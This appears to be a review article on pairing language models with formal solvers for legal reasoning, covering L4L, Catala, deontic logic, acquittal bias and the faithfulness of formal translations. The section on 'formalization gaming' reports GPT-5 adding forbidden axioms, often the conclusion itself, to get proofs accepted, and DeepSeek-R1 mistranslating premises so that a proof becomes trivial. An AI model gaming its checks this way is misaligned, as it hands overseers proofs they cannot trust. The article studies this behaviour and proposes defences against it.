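An abstention is more useful if it comes with the question that would resolve it. Computing minimal correction subsets is one way to find such questions. Singh and colleagues define a minimal correction subset as a set of statements whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, where removing only part of the set would not.

Suppose that under the theft rule, intending either to sell or to keep the bicycle counts as an intention to deprive. The file establishes that Mara took it and that it belonged to Jonas. The model has also made three assumptions:

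- Mara did not believe that Jonas would consent.
- She meant to sell the bicycle.
- She meant to keep it if nobody bought it.

Theft follows from all this, so adding ¬Theft(mara, bicycle) makes the set unsatisfiable. Dropping the assumption about consent makes it satisfiable again. Dropping both the plan to sell and the plan to keep the bicycle also works, but dropping only one of them does not, because the other still meets the condition. There are therefore two minimal correction subsets, one with a single assumption and one with two. A correction subset is minimal if every assumption in it is needed, even if another correction subset is smaller.

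A lawyer could then consider whether Mara might have believed that Jonas would agree, and whether she might have planned neither to sell the bicycle nor to keep it. If the answer to both questions is no, the verdict stands under this rule.

Wang and colleagues propose a related search that starts from an undetermined result and looks for the fewest assumptions that would settle it. One contract in their data lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This leaves undetermined whether the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the purpose of the disclosure may not be written there. A lawyer could probably settle this in minutes by reading the agreement. Wang and colleagues present the search as future work and have not tried it with lawyers.

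So far, the evidence that such feedback helps comes from language models. VERGE identifies the claims the model should revise, and Singh and colleagues compared accuracy with and without this feedback. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, which require no knowledge of law, it raised accuracy by 6.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 8.7 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

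*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* similarly describes a system that holds the law fixed and looks for the fewest changes to the facts that would make the conduct legal. This could show a company what it should have done differently. In all these methods, the solver can choose only among statements that someone has already formalized. For example, it cannot check for consent if nobody wrote a predicate for it.

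### L4L: prosecution, defense, solver and judge

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these checks in L4L, a system for Chinese criminal cases. L4L first appeared in November 2025, and a revised version from March 2026 runs on GPT-5.2.

Before L4L handles any case, a language model turns articles of the Criminal Law and official judicial interpretations into formulas of this form:

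(ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard) → PenaltyRange

For theft, the article guard would test whether the conduct falls under Article 264, and the clause guards would determine which of its three sentencing bands applies. The team then runs the formulas on past cases and repairs them when the results are far from the known outcomes. As with RLJP, this rewards agreement with past outcomes rather than with the statute.

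For a new case, L4L treats each defendant separately. Two agents (language models with assigned roles) read the same text, a prosecution agent instructed to maximize conviction and a defense agent instructed to maximize acquittal. Each lists the facts and the articles that may apply, and another model translates the lists into formulas. The solver, Z3, discards any article whose guard is incompatible with the facts, then tests the clauses of the remaining articles. If Z3 finds a conflict or cannot decide, L4L gives no verdict and returns the conflicting statements for revision. Otherwise, a judge agent receives the surviving articles, their sentencing ranges and similar past cases, and writes the verdict, the sentence and the reasons.

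L4L keeps a clause if it is satisfiable together with the facts, which means only that the clause could apply. With nothing in the file about Mara's belief, L4L would therefore keep theft, even though the same solver could have shown that the point was undetermined. The order of the tests could make this worse. For drug trafficking, L4L tries the clauses from harshest to mildest and stops at the first satisfiable one. If a file gave no weight for the drugs, and no default value filled the gap, Z3 would select the harshest clause that depended only on weight. L4L has some protection against this, since it fills in certain missing values by default and, in Chen and colleagues' worked example, keeps the article on repeat offenders only if evidence supports an earlier sentence. SOLAR, an earlier system, sets a stricter standard. According to *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026),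 its solver derives only conclusions that the rules and facts entail.

The worked example also contains an extraction error. A man named Gong hands over 10 grams of the drug MDMA, but both agents record 6 grams. The error doesn't change the result here, because the threshold for the next sentencing band is 20 grams and Z3 correctly selects the band of up to three years. With a threshold of 8 grams, Z3 would have selected the wrong band. Having two opposed agents doesn't help when both make the same mistake, but a link from the recorded weight to its passage in the case could have exposed the error.

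Chen and colleagues compared L4L with two Chinese legal models, LexiLaw and DISC-LawLLM, and with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.2. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is the most informative because L4L runs on it. The table shows results on two datasets, LeCaRDv2 and LEEC. "Specific" articles define particular crimes, and "general" ones cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending. The sentencing error is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

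| Measure | LeCaRDv2: GPT-5.2 | LeCaRDv2: L4L | LEEC: GPT-5.2 | LEEC: L4L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific articles, F1 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| General articles, F1 | 31.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 45.5 |
| Sentencing error, months | 14.5 | 12.7 | 28.5 | 23.0 |

None of the other models scored above 70.0 on specific articles in LeCaRDv2. L4L's gain comes from precision, which rose from 70.7% to 81.0%, while recall fell from 81.1% to 77.1%. L4L dropped many wrong articles and some right ones. In a separate test, the team changed facts so that different articles should apply. L4L identified 62.6% of the affected articles and GPT-5.2 59.6%. An average case takes about ten model calls and 107 seconds, and costs eight cents.

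When the team removed the formal reasoning from L4L, F1 on specific articles fell from 79.0 to 61.0, far below what GPT-5.2 scores on its own. The rest of the pipeline therefore apparently hurts performance unless the solver corrects its errors. The full system gains 3.5 points over the plain model. Its average sentencing error, a different measure from the one in the table, is only half a month lower, at 8.3 months compared with 8.8. The same team's 2026 paper on LexGuard reports the same main accuracy figures under the new name, so it isn't independent confirmation.

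The judge agent can depart from the solver's result. Chen and colleagues report that it followed the result 94.6% of the time on LeCaRDv2 and 97.2% on LEEC. By that measure, about one decision in 19 on LeCaRDv2 did not match what Z3 had approved. Most of these departures may concern sentencing, because the article scores are identical with and without the judge agent. The agent seems useful, since average sentencing error rises from 8.3 to 11.9 months without it. A short program could compare the agent's articles and sentence with Z3's output and hold back any decision that doesn't match, but L4L's design ends with the judge agent. The written reasons are harder to check because they are ordinary prose.

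*Enhancing LLMs in Legal Judgment Prediction via Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, takes a similar approach. A language model translates the text into symbols, an external solver determines whether the conduct violates particular articles, and the model then interprets the solver's output to produce a readable answer. The paper reports significantly better results than general-purpose and legal language models. Since a language model also writes the final answer here, that answer needs the same comparison with the solver's output.

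### A conflict in the tax code

A solver can also examine a statute before any case arises. Under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, or $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly. They normally need to have owned and used the home for two of the previous five years. If they sell early because of a new job, for example, the limit shrinks in proportion. The statute applies this reduction to the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't settle which limit applies when only one spouse meets the two-year test.

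The standard example is a husband who has owned and lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her job moves. On one reading, each spouse has a separate limit, $250,000 for him and half of that for her, for a total of $375,000. On the other, the couple gets the joint limit of $500,000.

The tax scholar Lawsky identified this conflict. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes how she encoded both readings and used Z3 to look for facts on which they give different amounts. Z3 checks whether "the two amounts differ" can be true together with the rules. If it can, the solution describes a couple for whom the statute has two answers.

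Yadamsuren and colleagues then tested whether language models could help find the same conflict. They gave GPT-4o the statute with three prompts, each run once. It found the conflict only when the prompt quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable", and attaching Prolog rules did not change that. They also had GPT-4o write the section as a Prolog program. GPT-5 compared this program with Lawsky's published code and found four major errors. The program contained only one of the two readings, so it could not detect a conflict between them. It also let one spouse's history count for both, reduced the limit for couples who had met the two-year test, and ignored two of the three periods that determine the reduction.

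Once corrected, the program gave $500,000 under both readings for a couple who fully qualified, and it reproduced the known conflict for the couple who sold early. It gives the same result on every run, which the paper's title calls "deterministic", but it would do so even with the four errors still in it. Since the corrections relied on code that already modeled the conflict, the study is better evidence that Prolog can reproduce a known inconsistency than that a language model and Prolog can discover a new one. Tax regulations have already resolved the conflict in favor of adding the spouses' separate limits, but a program that contains only the statute will still report it.

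## Which parts of the law are hard to write as rules?

A solver applies only what someone has written as a rule. Section 121 is mostly arithmetic and fits that form fairly well. Much other law has exceptions that nobody can list in full, vague terms, duties that people can break, and questions that only a judge can settle.

### Exceptions

Suppose a criminal code punishes people who injure others on purpose, but not those who act in self-defense. A direct translation gives two rules:

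∀x ∀y (InjuresOnPurpose(x, y) → Guilty(x))

∀x ∀y (SelfDefense(x, y) → ¬Guilty(x))

Suppose Jonas swings a bicycle lock at Mara, and she deliberately pushes him over to stop him, breaking his wrist. One rule makes her guilty of injuring him, and another makes her not guilty because she was defending herself. In first-order logic both conclusions stand, because a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows. New facts often do cancel conclusions in court, where the case against Mara looks complete until her lawyer shows that Jonas attacked first.

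One fix is to add ¬SelfDefense(x, y) to the first rule. But the code probably also excuses children, people with certain mental illnesses and people who act to prevent a greater danger. The rule would need a condition for each, and another whenever a legislature or court adds a defense. An SMT solver would also need an explicit value for every condition, even if nobody has suggested that Mara is a child or mentally ill.

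A defeasible rule avoids this because it holds unless an exception applies. Default logic writes such a rule in three parts:

InjuresOnPurpose(x, y) : ¬SelfDefense(x, y) / Guilty(x)

In words, the rule allows the conclusion that x is guilty if x injured y on purpose and the known facts are consistent with x not having acted in self-defense. Once the file establishes SelfDefense(mara, jonas), the rule no longer applies, and no contradiction arises. Prolog's "cannot prove" sign has a similar effect. Prioritized default logic also ranks the rules, so a drafter can add an exception as a separate, higher-ranking rule without changing the general one.

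Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built a programming language on this logic, because statutes tend to state a general case first and its exceptions later. Their main example is section 121. Slightly simplified, the limits on the tax-free gain look like this in Catala:

- definition gain_cap equals $250,000
- exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000

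Paragraph A covers married couples filing jointly who meet the ownership and use tests. Such a couple satisfies both definitions, and the word "exception" gives priority to the higher limit. Without that word, the program would stop with an error, since Catala never picks between two applicable definitions on its own. It works through each general rule and its exceptions as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, Catala uses its value.
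- If two or more apply, it reports a conflict.
- If none applies and the general rule's condition holds, it uses the general value.
- If none applies and that condition fails, the result is empty.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes an extension of Catala, treats a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and an empty result as a gap in it. Merigoux and colleagues note that a conflict may also be the programmer's mistake. A lawyer would have to find out whether the statute or the program caused it.

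Catala code sits next to the paragraph of law it translates, and writing it exposes points that the statute leaves implicit, such as whether the years someone owns a home must overlap with the years they live in it (they need not). While coding French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the government's own program. The French public finance administration has since used Catala for parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). COHUBICOL's *Catala* raises the same objection about authority that arose with the British Nationality Act program, and adds that programmers must keep revising the code as courts change their interpretations.

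These objections concern who writes the rules and keeps them up to date. Exceptions are largely a solved problem in logic. But default logic cannot be used to determine whether Mara acted in self-defense, which in many countries depends on whether she used reasonable force.

### Vague terms

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a simpler case in 1961, a bylaw that bans vehicles from a park:

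∀x (Vehicle(x) → ¬AllowedInPark(x))

The formula is a faithful translation and a solver will apply it without error, but neither determines whether Mara's bicycle is a vehicle. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". For "vehicle", the core includes cars, and the penumbra includes bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial. He called this feature of language open texture, and thought that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra. "Reasonable force" is harder to write as a rule than "vehicle", because whether it covers a push depends on the attack, the alternatives and much else.

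In *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*, Hude proposes using Hart's distinction to divide the work between encoded rules and a language model. The rules would decide the easy cases, and the model would predict the likely answer only where the rules don't settle it. Hude stresses that such a prediction carries no authority and can only inform a human decision. The proposal is a plan for a doctoral project, so there are no results yet.

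Its weak point is that something has to recognize a hard case. If a language model reads that Mara rode an electric scooter and writes Vehicle(scooter), the rule applies and the case looks easy, but the model has settled the only doubtful question before the rules are applied. A safer design would mark Vehicle as an open-textured predicate in advance and send unusual instances to a person. Another option is to keep both answers. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the language s(LAW), which generates a separate answer for each way of resolving an ambiguity, such as "banned if scooters are vehicles" and "allowed if they are not".

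Heydari and Leowald propose having a program check only the structure of a vague argument. Their example is the power of the US Congress to regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, which courts assess with five factors. A language model marks each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and gives a reason, and the program checks that all the factors are present and in the right order. Whether an activity is "economic in nature" remains a matter of judgment. The check can also include a contestable view of the law. In their version, a regulation fails if the activity is not economic, regardless of the other factors, which is a claim about how much weight each factor has. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested the design against other systems.

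Drawing on the philosopher John Horty, they also argue that precedent gradually settles the penumbra, the cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a motorized scooter as a vehicle if it poses the same danger. A child's tricycle is ridden for fun but poses no such danger, so it is not a vehicle. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way.

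This seems right for many everyday terms, but one of the cases Heydari and Leowald cite shows its limits. Because of an earlier decision about a similar platform, a US appeals court treated it as settled that a dredge was not a "vessel". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the dredge was a vessel. A rule drawn from the earlier decision would have answered the question clearly and consistently, but incorrectly.

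### Duties and permissions

Under a Danish guideline on grants for students with disabilities, an agency that asks an applicant for more information must set a deadline. In first-order logic, with x for an application:

∀x (AsksForInformation(x) → SetsDeadline(x))

If the agency asks but forgets to set the deadline, the facts contradict the formula but not the guideline, which is still in force and which the agency has broken. First-order logic describes what is the case and has no separate way to express what ought to be. A programmer can add a predicate such as MustSetDeadline(x), but the predicate alone does not specify how duties relate to permissions or to each other.

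Deontic logic adds operators for this. O(p) means that p ought to be the case, and p is permitted if ¬p is not obligatory. In the standard version, O(p) and O(p → q) together give O(q), and O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both hold. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this breaks down when someone violates a duty. Here is a legal version of his puzzle, about a factory:

- It must not spill chemicals: O(¬Spill)
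- It ought to be that if it does not spill any, it does not report a spill: O(¬Spill → ¬Report)
- If it does spill some, it must report it: Spill → O(Report)
- It spills some: Spill

O(¬Spill) and O(¬Spill → ¬Report) imply O(¬Report), while Spill and Spill → O(Report) imply O(Report). The factory must both report and not report, which the logic rules out, even though a regulator could sensibly impose all three duties and factories do have spills. The problem is that duties that assume everyone obeys the law can contradict duties that arise after a breach. Law has many duties of the second kind, including damages, fines and notices, so a formal system has to keep track of what has gone wrong so far as well as marking some formulas with an O.

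One practical response is to model the case as a process. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Danish grants with Dynamic Condition Response graphs, which Danish authorities already use to manage cases. The graph records whether each step has happened, whether it is due and whether it is currently relevant. When the case manager asks for medical information, setting a deadline becomes possible and due, and it stays due if the manager forgets. If the applicant asks for an extension, the manager has to decide on a deadline again but may keep the old one. A language model would talk with the applicant while the graph determines which steps are open.

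The graph uses "due" for more than legal duties. It also marks sending the medical information as due, although if an applicant sends nothing, the agency only decides on the information it has, and often rejects the application. A lawyer would still need to identify which steps are legal duties.

Rules about duties may be harder for a language model to write than ordinary rules. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 translated four legal statements into a logic for expressing duties. The model relied on a programming interface that did not exist, and the author did not notice three of its failures until preparing the paper. The test is too small and the model too old to show how common such errors are now, but the test suggests that a careful reader can miss them.

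### Sentences, evidence and acquittals

The law sometimes leaves a question open on purpose. For example, the middle band for theft carries a sentence of 3 to 10 years. A rule can exclude a sentence of twelve years but cannot determine whether it should be four years or six, which may partly explain why RLJP did worse on prison terms than on charges. At best, a rule can set the range, check that the sentence falls within it and leave the choice to the judge.

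It is also hard to write rules for weighing evidence. The theft rule starts from Takes(mara, bicycle), but the trial may depend on whether to believe the witness who says that she took it. *Programming Languages and Law* reports that the language PROLEG handles missing evidence by giving conclusions a default value that follows the burden of proof. A rule of this kind cannot determine how credible the witness is.

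When a charge isn't proved, the court should acquit, but acquittals are nearly absent from the data. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the acquittal rate in China's public prosecutions has been below 0.1% since 2010, because prosecutors drop most doubtful cases before trial. Some studies also group the few acquittals with other outcomes. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes one that put them in the same class as prison terms under four months. A model trained only on convictions tends to predict a charge for every defendant.

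Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, who are not the RLJP team, built the LJPIV dataset to address this. The name stands for "Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts". It follows three questions that courts ask in countries such as Germany, Japan and China:

- Does the conduct meet the elements of the offense?
- Was it justified, for example as self-defense?
- Can the court hold this person responsible, given their age and mental state?

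The team took convictions from three existing datasets, including CAIL2018, and had a language model rewrite a random half so that the defendant was innocent. In one rewritten case, the defendant cuts 3 cubic meters of wood, below the 10 at which illegal logging becomes a crime. Five annotators checked samples over five rounds. In 60% of the innocent cases, the defendant's conduct doesn't meet the elements of the offense. In another 20% the conduct is justified, and in the remaining 20% the defendant isn't criminally responsible. The dataset has 1,120 cases for training and 1,140 for testing, 560 of them from CAIL2018.

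A model answers the three questions separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers. The defendant is guilty of the charge only if there is no justification and the defendant is criminally responsible. The question about responsibility misstates Chinese law. It automatically clears defendants who are deaf, mute or blind, whereas Article 19 of the Criminal Law only gives judges discretion to reduce or waive the punishment of deaf-mute or blind offenders.

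On the CAIL2018 test cases, the Chinese legal model DISC-LawLLM got 61.07% of the guilty cases right and none of the innocent ones. Qwen2-7B, a small general model, got 29.8% of all cases right when asked directly and 50.7% with the three questions. A program that always answered "innocent" would score 50%. Training raised Qwen2-7B's score to 87.0% with the three questions and 82.7% without them, so most of the gain came from training on innocent cases. On the other two datasets, the model trained with the three questions scored 68.0% and 56.3%.

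*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tests this approach on real acquittals. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 Korean trial court judgments, including 2,121 acquittals, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on LJPIV. The trained model predicted guilty verdicts for 9.3% of the innocent defendants in LJPIV's CAIL2018 cases, but for 82.9% of the defendants acquitted by Korean courts. Jeong and Lee attribute this to artificial cues in the rewritten cases. Those cues may be part of the reason, but the same model did about as badly without the training, and the test also switched from Chinese to Korean law.

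Their own system, OBJECTION, needs no training. After answering each of the three questions, the model looks for reasonable doubt as a defense lawyer, then answers again as the judge. The table shows the results on the Korean cases.

| Model and method | Acquitted people called guilty | Convicted people called not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, three questions | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on LJPIV | 82.9% | 50.1% |
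| Qwen2.5-7B, OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three questions | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OBJECTION | 46.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, three questions | 90.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, OBJECTION | 29.9% | 36.1% |

With Qwen and Gemma, the lawyer greatly reduced the share of acquitted defendants called guilty, but it also led to many more wrong acquittals. With Llama, it increased that share. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the share barely changed, from 59.7% to 58.5%. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the line between guilty and not guilty, not as an aid to reasoning.

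Their breakdown of the Qwen results fits that description. The error rate fell to between 13% and 17% for all three grounds of acquittal, even though many of the acquittals on the elements of the offense were for lack of proof. The model's input is the prosecution's account of the facts, which may not show that proof was missing, so some of its correct answers probably come from a general tendency to answer "not guilty". OBJECTION also wrongly acquitted 404 people, 370 of them on the elements of the offense. In about 68% of those 370 cases, the model's reasoning found the elements satisfied, but its answer was still no. A program could catch that mismatch if the model recorded each element as a formal condition.

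Lu and colleagues study the decision before trial, where the missing cases are. They collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors and tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The best F1 scores were 0.93 for prosecution, 0.83 for insufficient evidence, 0.61 for conduct that was not a crime or carried no liability, and 0.58 for cases in which the prosecutor found guilt but chose not to prosecute. The score for insufficient evidence is surprisingly high. One reason may be that the input lists the evidence, unlike the input in CAIL2018. It also records whether a case went back for further investigation, which could be a sign that the evidence was weak.

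The low score for discretionary decisions makes sense if no rule determines them. Rewarding a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for correct answers on a training set with many such cases did not help. After training, it identified 95% of the discretionary decisions, up from 16%, but only 14% of its "discretionary" answers were right, down from 37%. As with the defense lawyer, the model had mostly learned to give one answer more often.

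### Decisions that suit rules

Merigoux and colleagues intend Catala for law that defines its terms clearly and calls for little judgment, such as taxes, family benefits, pensions and fixed penalties. Deadlines are also good candidates for writing as rules, and a reviewer can check every step with a calendar. Heydari and Leowald explain that under the German Civil Code, the day of the triggering event does not count, a period of months ends on the last day of the final month if that month lacks the matching date, and a deadline on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. One month from an event on 31 January 2027 therefore ends on 28 February, which is a Sunday, so the deadline is Monday, 1 March.

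Most areas of law mix exact questions with matters of judgment. Even section 121 depends on which home is someone's "principal residence", which takes judgment when a person divides the year between two houses. A theft trial includes some exact questions, such as the defendant's age, whether the value reaches the threshold and whether the sentence falls within the band. Intermediate rules suit the exact questions in any field. For the rest, a rule can list what the judge has to decide and record the answers.

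## Does the formal rule mean what the legal text means?

Even where the law is exact, a formal rule is useful only if it states what the law states. Suppose a model translates the definition of theft but leaves out the intention to deprive:

∀x ∀y ((Takes(x, y) ∧ BelongsToAnother(x, y) ∧ Dishonest(x, y)) → Theft(x, y))

Mara borrows Jonas's bicycle for two hours, knowing that he would refuse. If the file records this as dishonest, all three conditions of the formal rule hold, and a solver will derive that she is a thief. The program runs and every step of the derivation is valid, but the formal rule differs from the one Parliament enacted.

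Mistakes of this kind have been expensive even without language models. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to raise debts against welfare recipients. Legal errors in its code led to hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars, according to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023).

### Four kinds of error

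*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four categories. The paper covers general logic problems, but each category has a counterpart in the theft rules. An axiom here is a formula that a proof may take as given.

| Error | What the model does | Example from theft law |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Uses the wrong connective, quantifier, predicate or name, or reverses an if-then | Writes "and" for "or" between the excusing beliefs in section 2, so believing that the owner would consent no longer helps a taker who knows she has no right to the thing |
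| Fabrication | Adds an axiom with no basis in the text | Adds that anyone who sells a thing within a day took it dishonestly, or simply adds Theft(mara, bicycle) |
| Omission | Leaves out a sentence or a condition | Leaves out section 2 altogether, so no belief ever excuses the taker |
| Contradiction | Writes axioms that cannot all be true | Writes that the bicycle belongs to Jonas and that it does not, so every conclusion follows |

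A solver can find a contradiction in the formulas without the statute. The other errors can leave the formulas consistent, so finding them requires comparing the formulas with the statute.

Some errors block a proof that should succeed, while others allow a proof that should fail. Kim and colleagues call the second kind of error "formalization gaming". They define it by its effect, so it does not require intent.

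### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. Each problem has a few English premises and a conclusion, which the model must label true, false or uncertain. The model must also translate the premises and conclusion into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and prove its answer there. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms but can't compare the axioms with the English premises, so a model could get a proof accepted by changing the axioms.

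In the first part of the experiment, the model wrote the translation and the proof in one pass. In some runs, it could choose its answer. In others, the prompt told it to prove "true" or to prove "false", or to report failure if it couldn't. A third version of the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

This pressure mostly failed. Between 87% and 99% of the models' programs compiled, and when the models were free to choose and gave a definite answer, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. When the prompt asked for a proof of the wrong answer, they usually reported failure. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 124 wrong answers from these runs, and 95 of them rested on a faithful translation. The hint did have some effect, though the counts are small. Unfaithful translations made up 35% of the classified errors with the hint (17 cases) and 16% without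 it (12 cases). On some problems, a model "proved" the conclusion true in one run and false in another, often because the problem was faulty. In one, the premises state both that James works in the lab and that he does not.

In the second part, the model first wrote only the axioms and the statement to prove. It then received these back with instructions to write the proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts (303 problems, three runs each). Of the 105 additions the team classified, 59 stated the conclusion itself, 17 were everyday knowledge missing from the premises, 13 were made up and 12 created a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after a first proof had failed.

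DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but its errors were harder to find. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Nothing in the premises connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 represented the two separately, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. It gave the expected answer, "true", and the automated judge did not detect the error.

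A program can compare the axioms before and after the proof and reject any addition. Better still, a system could keep the approved axioms in a file that the model cannot edit and accept only proofs that use those axioms. That would have stopped GPT-5's additions but would not have helped with DeepSeek-R1's medal problem, where the fault was already in the axioms that a reviewer would have approved.

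Separating the stages also made the results less stable. The model translated the sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. A lawyer's approval of a rule therefore covers only the version that the lawyer read, and if the model translates the statute again for every case, someone has to check each new translation.

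These figures probably understate the errors. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found that it had missed an error in six, and a model can also reach a correct answer from a bad translation. The figures also come from non-legal problems, which have shorter sentences and fewer exceptions than statutes. Wang and colleagues found that models added unstated assumptions when they formalized contracts. How often today's models would add such assumptions when formalizing a statute is an open question.

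### Translating the rule back

For most statutes there is no approved formula to compare with a new one. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, get around this by making the model translate three times:

1. It turns the legal rule into a formula.
2. It turns the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. It turns that English into a second formula.

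The rule passes if the solver Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent.

The team tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code. When a rule failed, a model identified the translation step that seemed wrong and redid it, up to three times. After these retries, 79% to 86% passed.

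Passing is only weak evidence of fidelity. In a separate check, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. It classified the back-translation as unrelated to the original or in conflict with it for about 16% of the passing rules and 29% of the failing ones. That model is not specialized for law and is easily misled by wording. One of the researchers also read 25 of the formulas without knowing which had passed, and found 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones fully faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. With so few formulas, the difference could be due to chance.

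If those judgments are typical, most failures are false alarms, in which the first formula was right and a later translation went wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round-trip translation does not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct. A false alarm wastes some of a lawyer's time. Relying on a formula that passes the check despite an error would be worse, and this can happen when both formulas contain the same mistake.

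The theft rule at the start of this section would probably pass this check. It would translate back into something like "anyone who dishonestly takes what belongs to another commits theft". A model given only that sentence has no basis for adding an intention to deprive, so the second formula will match the first. Z3 would correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent, even though both are wrong because they omit that intention.

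Twenty-six of the Texas rules failed under every repair method with at least one of the models. Some needed a predicate that the team's fixed vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, or a numerical limit that depended on something else. The back-translation also restated some exceptions as positive rules, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. The method translates each rule on its own, but section 1 of the Theft Act depends on the next five sections for the meaning of its terms.

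One remedy for the shared mistake is to compare the back-translation with the original text. The sentence about taking dishonestly, for example, plainly leaves out part of section 1. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, all from programming and mathematics. One model described the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compared that description with the requirement. The first model isn't shown the requirement because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever formula comes next as sorting.

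Averaged over correct and defective pairs, the two-step method got 88% to 93% right, depending on the formal language. That was 4 to 6 percentage points better than a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance. Most of the gain came from accepting correct statements that the single model had rejected. For statements in Lean, the two-step method caught 88.4% of the defective ones, compared with 95.9% for the single model. If missing an error in a criminal statute is worse than an unnecessary review, the single model may be the better first screen. In a version where the judge also saw the formal statement, the two-step method's advantage shrank with stronger judges.

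### Tax law as code

Tax law allows a more direct test because a model's code can be compared with existing programs. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) built a benchmark from French provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. It has 591 provisions, 89 of them for testing, on subjects such as housing benefits, family allowances and income tax. A model receives the legal text and the relevant definitions and must write the Catala code.

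Four of the benchmark's five measures score how closely the model's code resembles the human version, and the fifth checks whether its syntax is valid. None involves running the code on a family's or taxpayer's facts. Lorenzo and colleagues report results on a par with code generation in other programming languages, but these are hard to interpret, as one of their examples shows. In the human version, a housing benefit rule applies from 1 January 2023 until the end of September. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialized in code, wrote an end date of 31 December. The published extracts of the two versions are otherwise identical, so a similarity score would be high, but they differ on whether the rule applies from October to December. The September end date may come from a later amendment, which the model may not have had. A similarity score can also be too low, because two quite different programs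 can give the same result in every case.

Worked examples are a better test. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 26 US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on 51 tax returns prepared by accountants. When GPT-6 translated the forms in a single pass, its program got every return right for the 2024 tax year and 95% for 2025. After automatic repairs using a separate set of returns, it got all of them right for both years. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had worst-case pass rates of 9% to 15% on complex tax code. The two tests differ, but progress has been so fast that the older figures are clearly no guide to current models.

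Tax forms are easier than statutes because officials have already done much of the interpretation and written the result for ordinary taxpayers. A perfect score on the returns also leaves parts of the program untested, because the returns used only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that depend on a taxpayer's circumstances. An error in one of the other branches would go unnoticed until someone whose circumstances required that branch filed a return.

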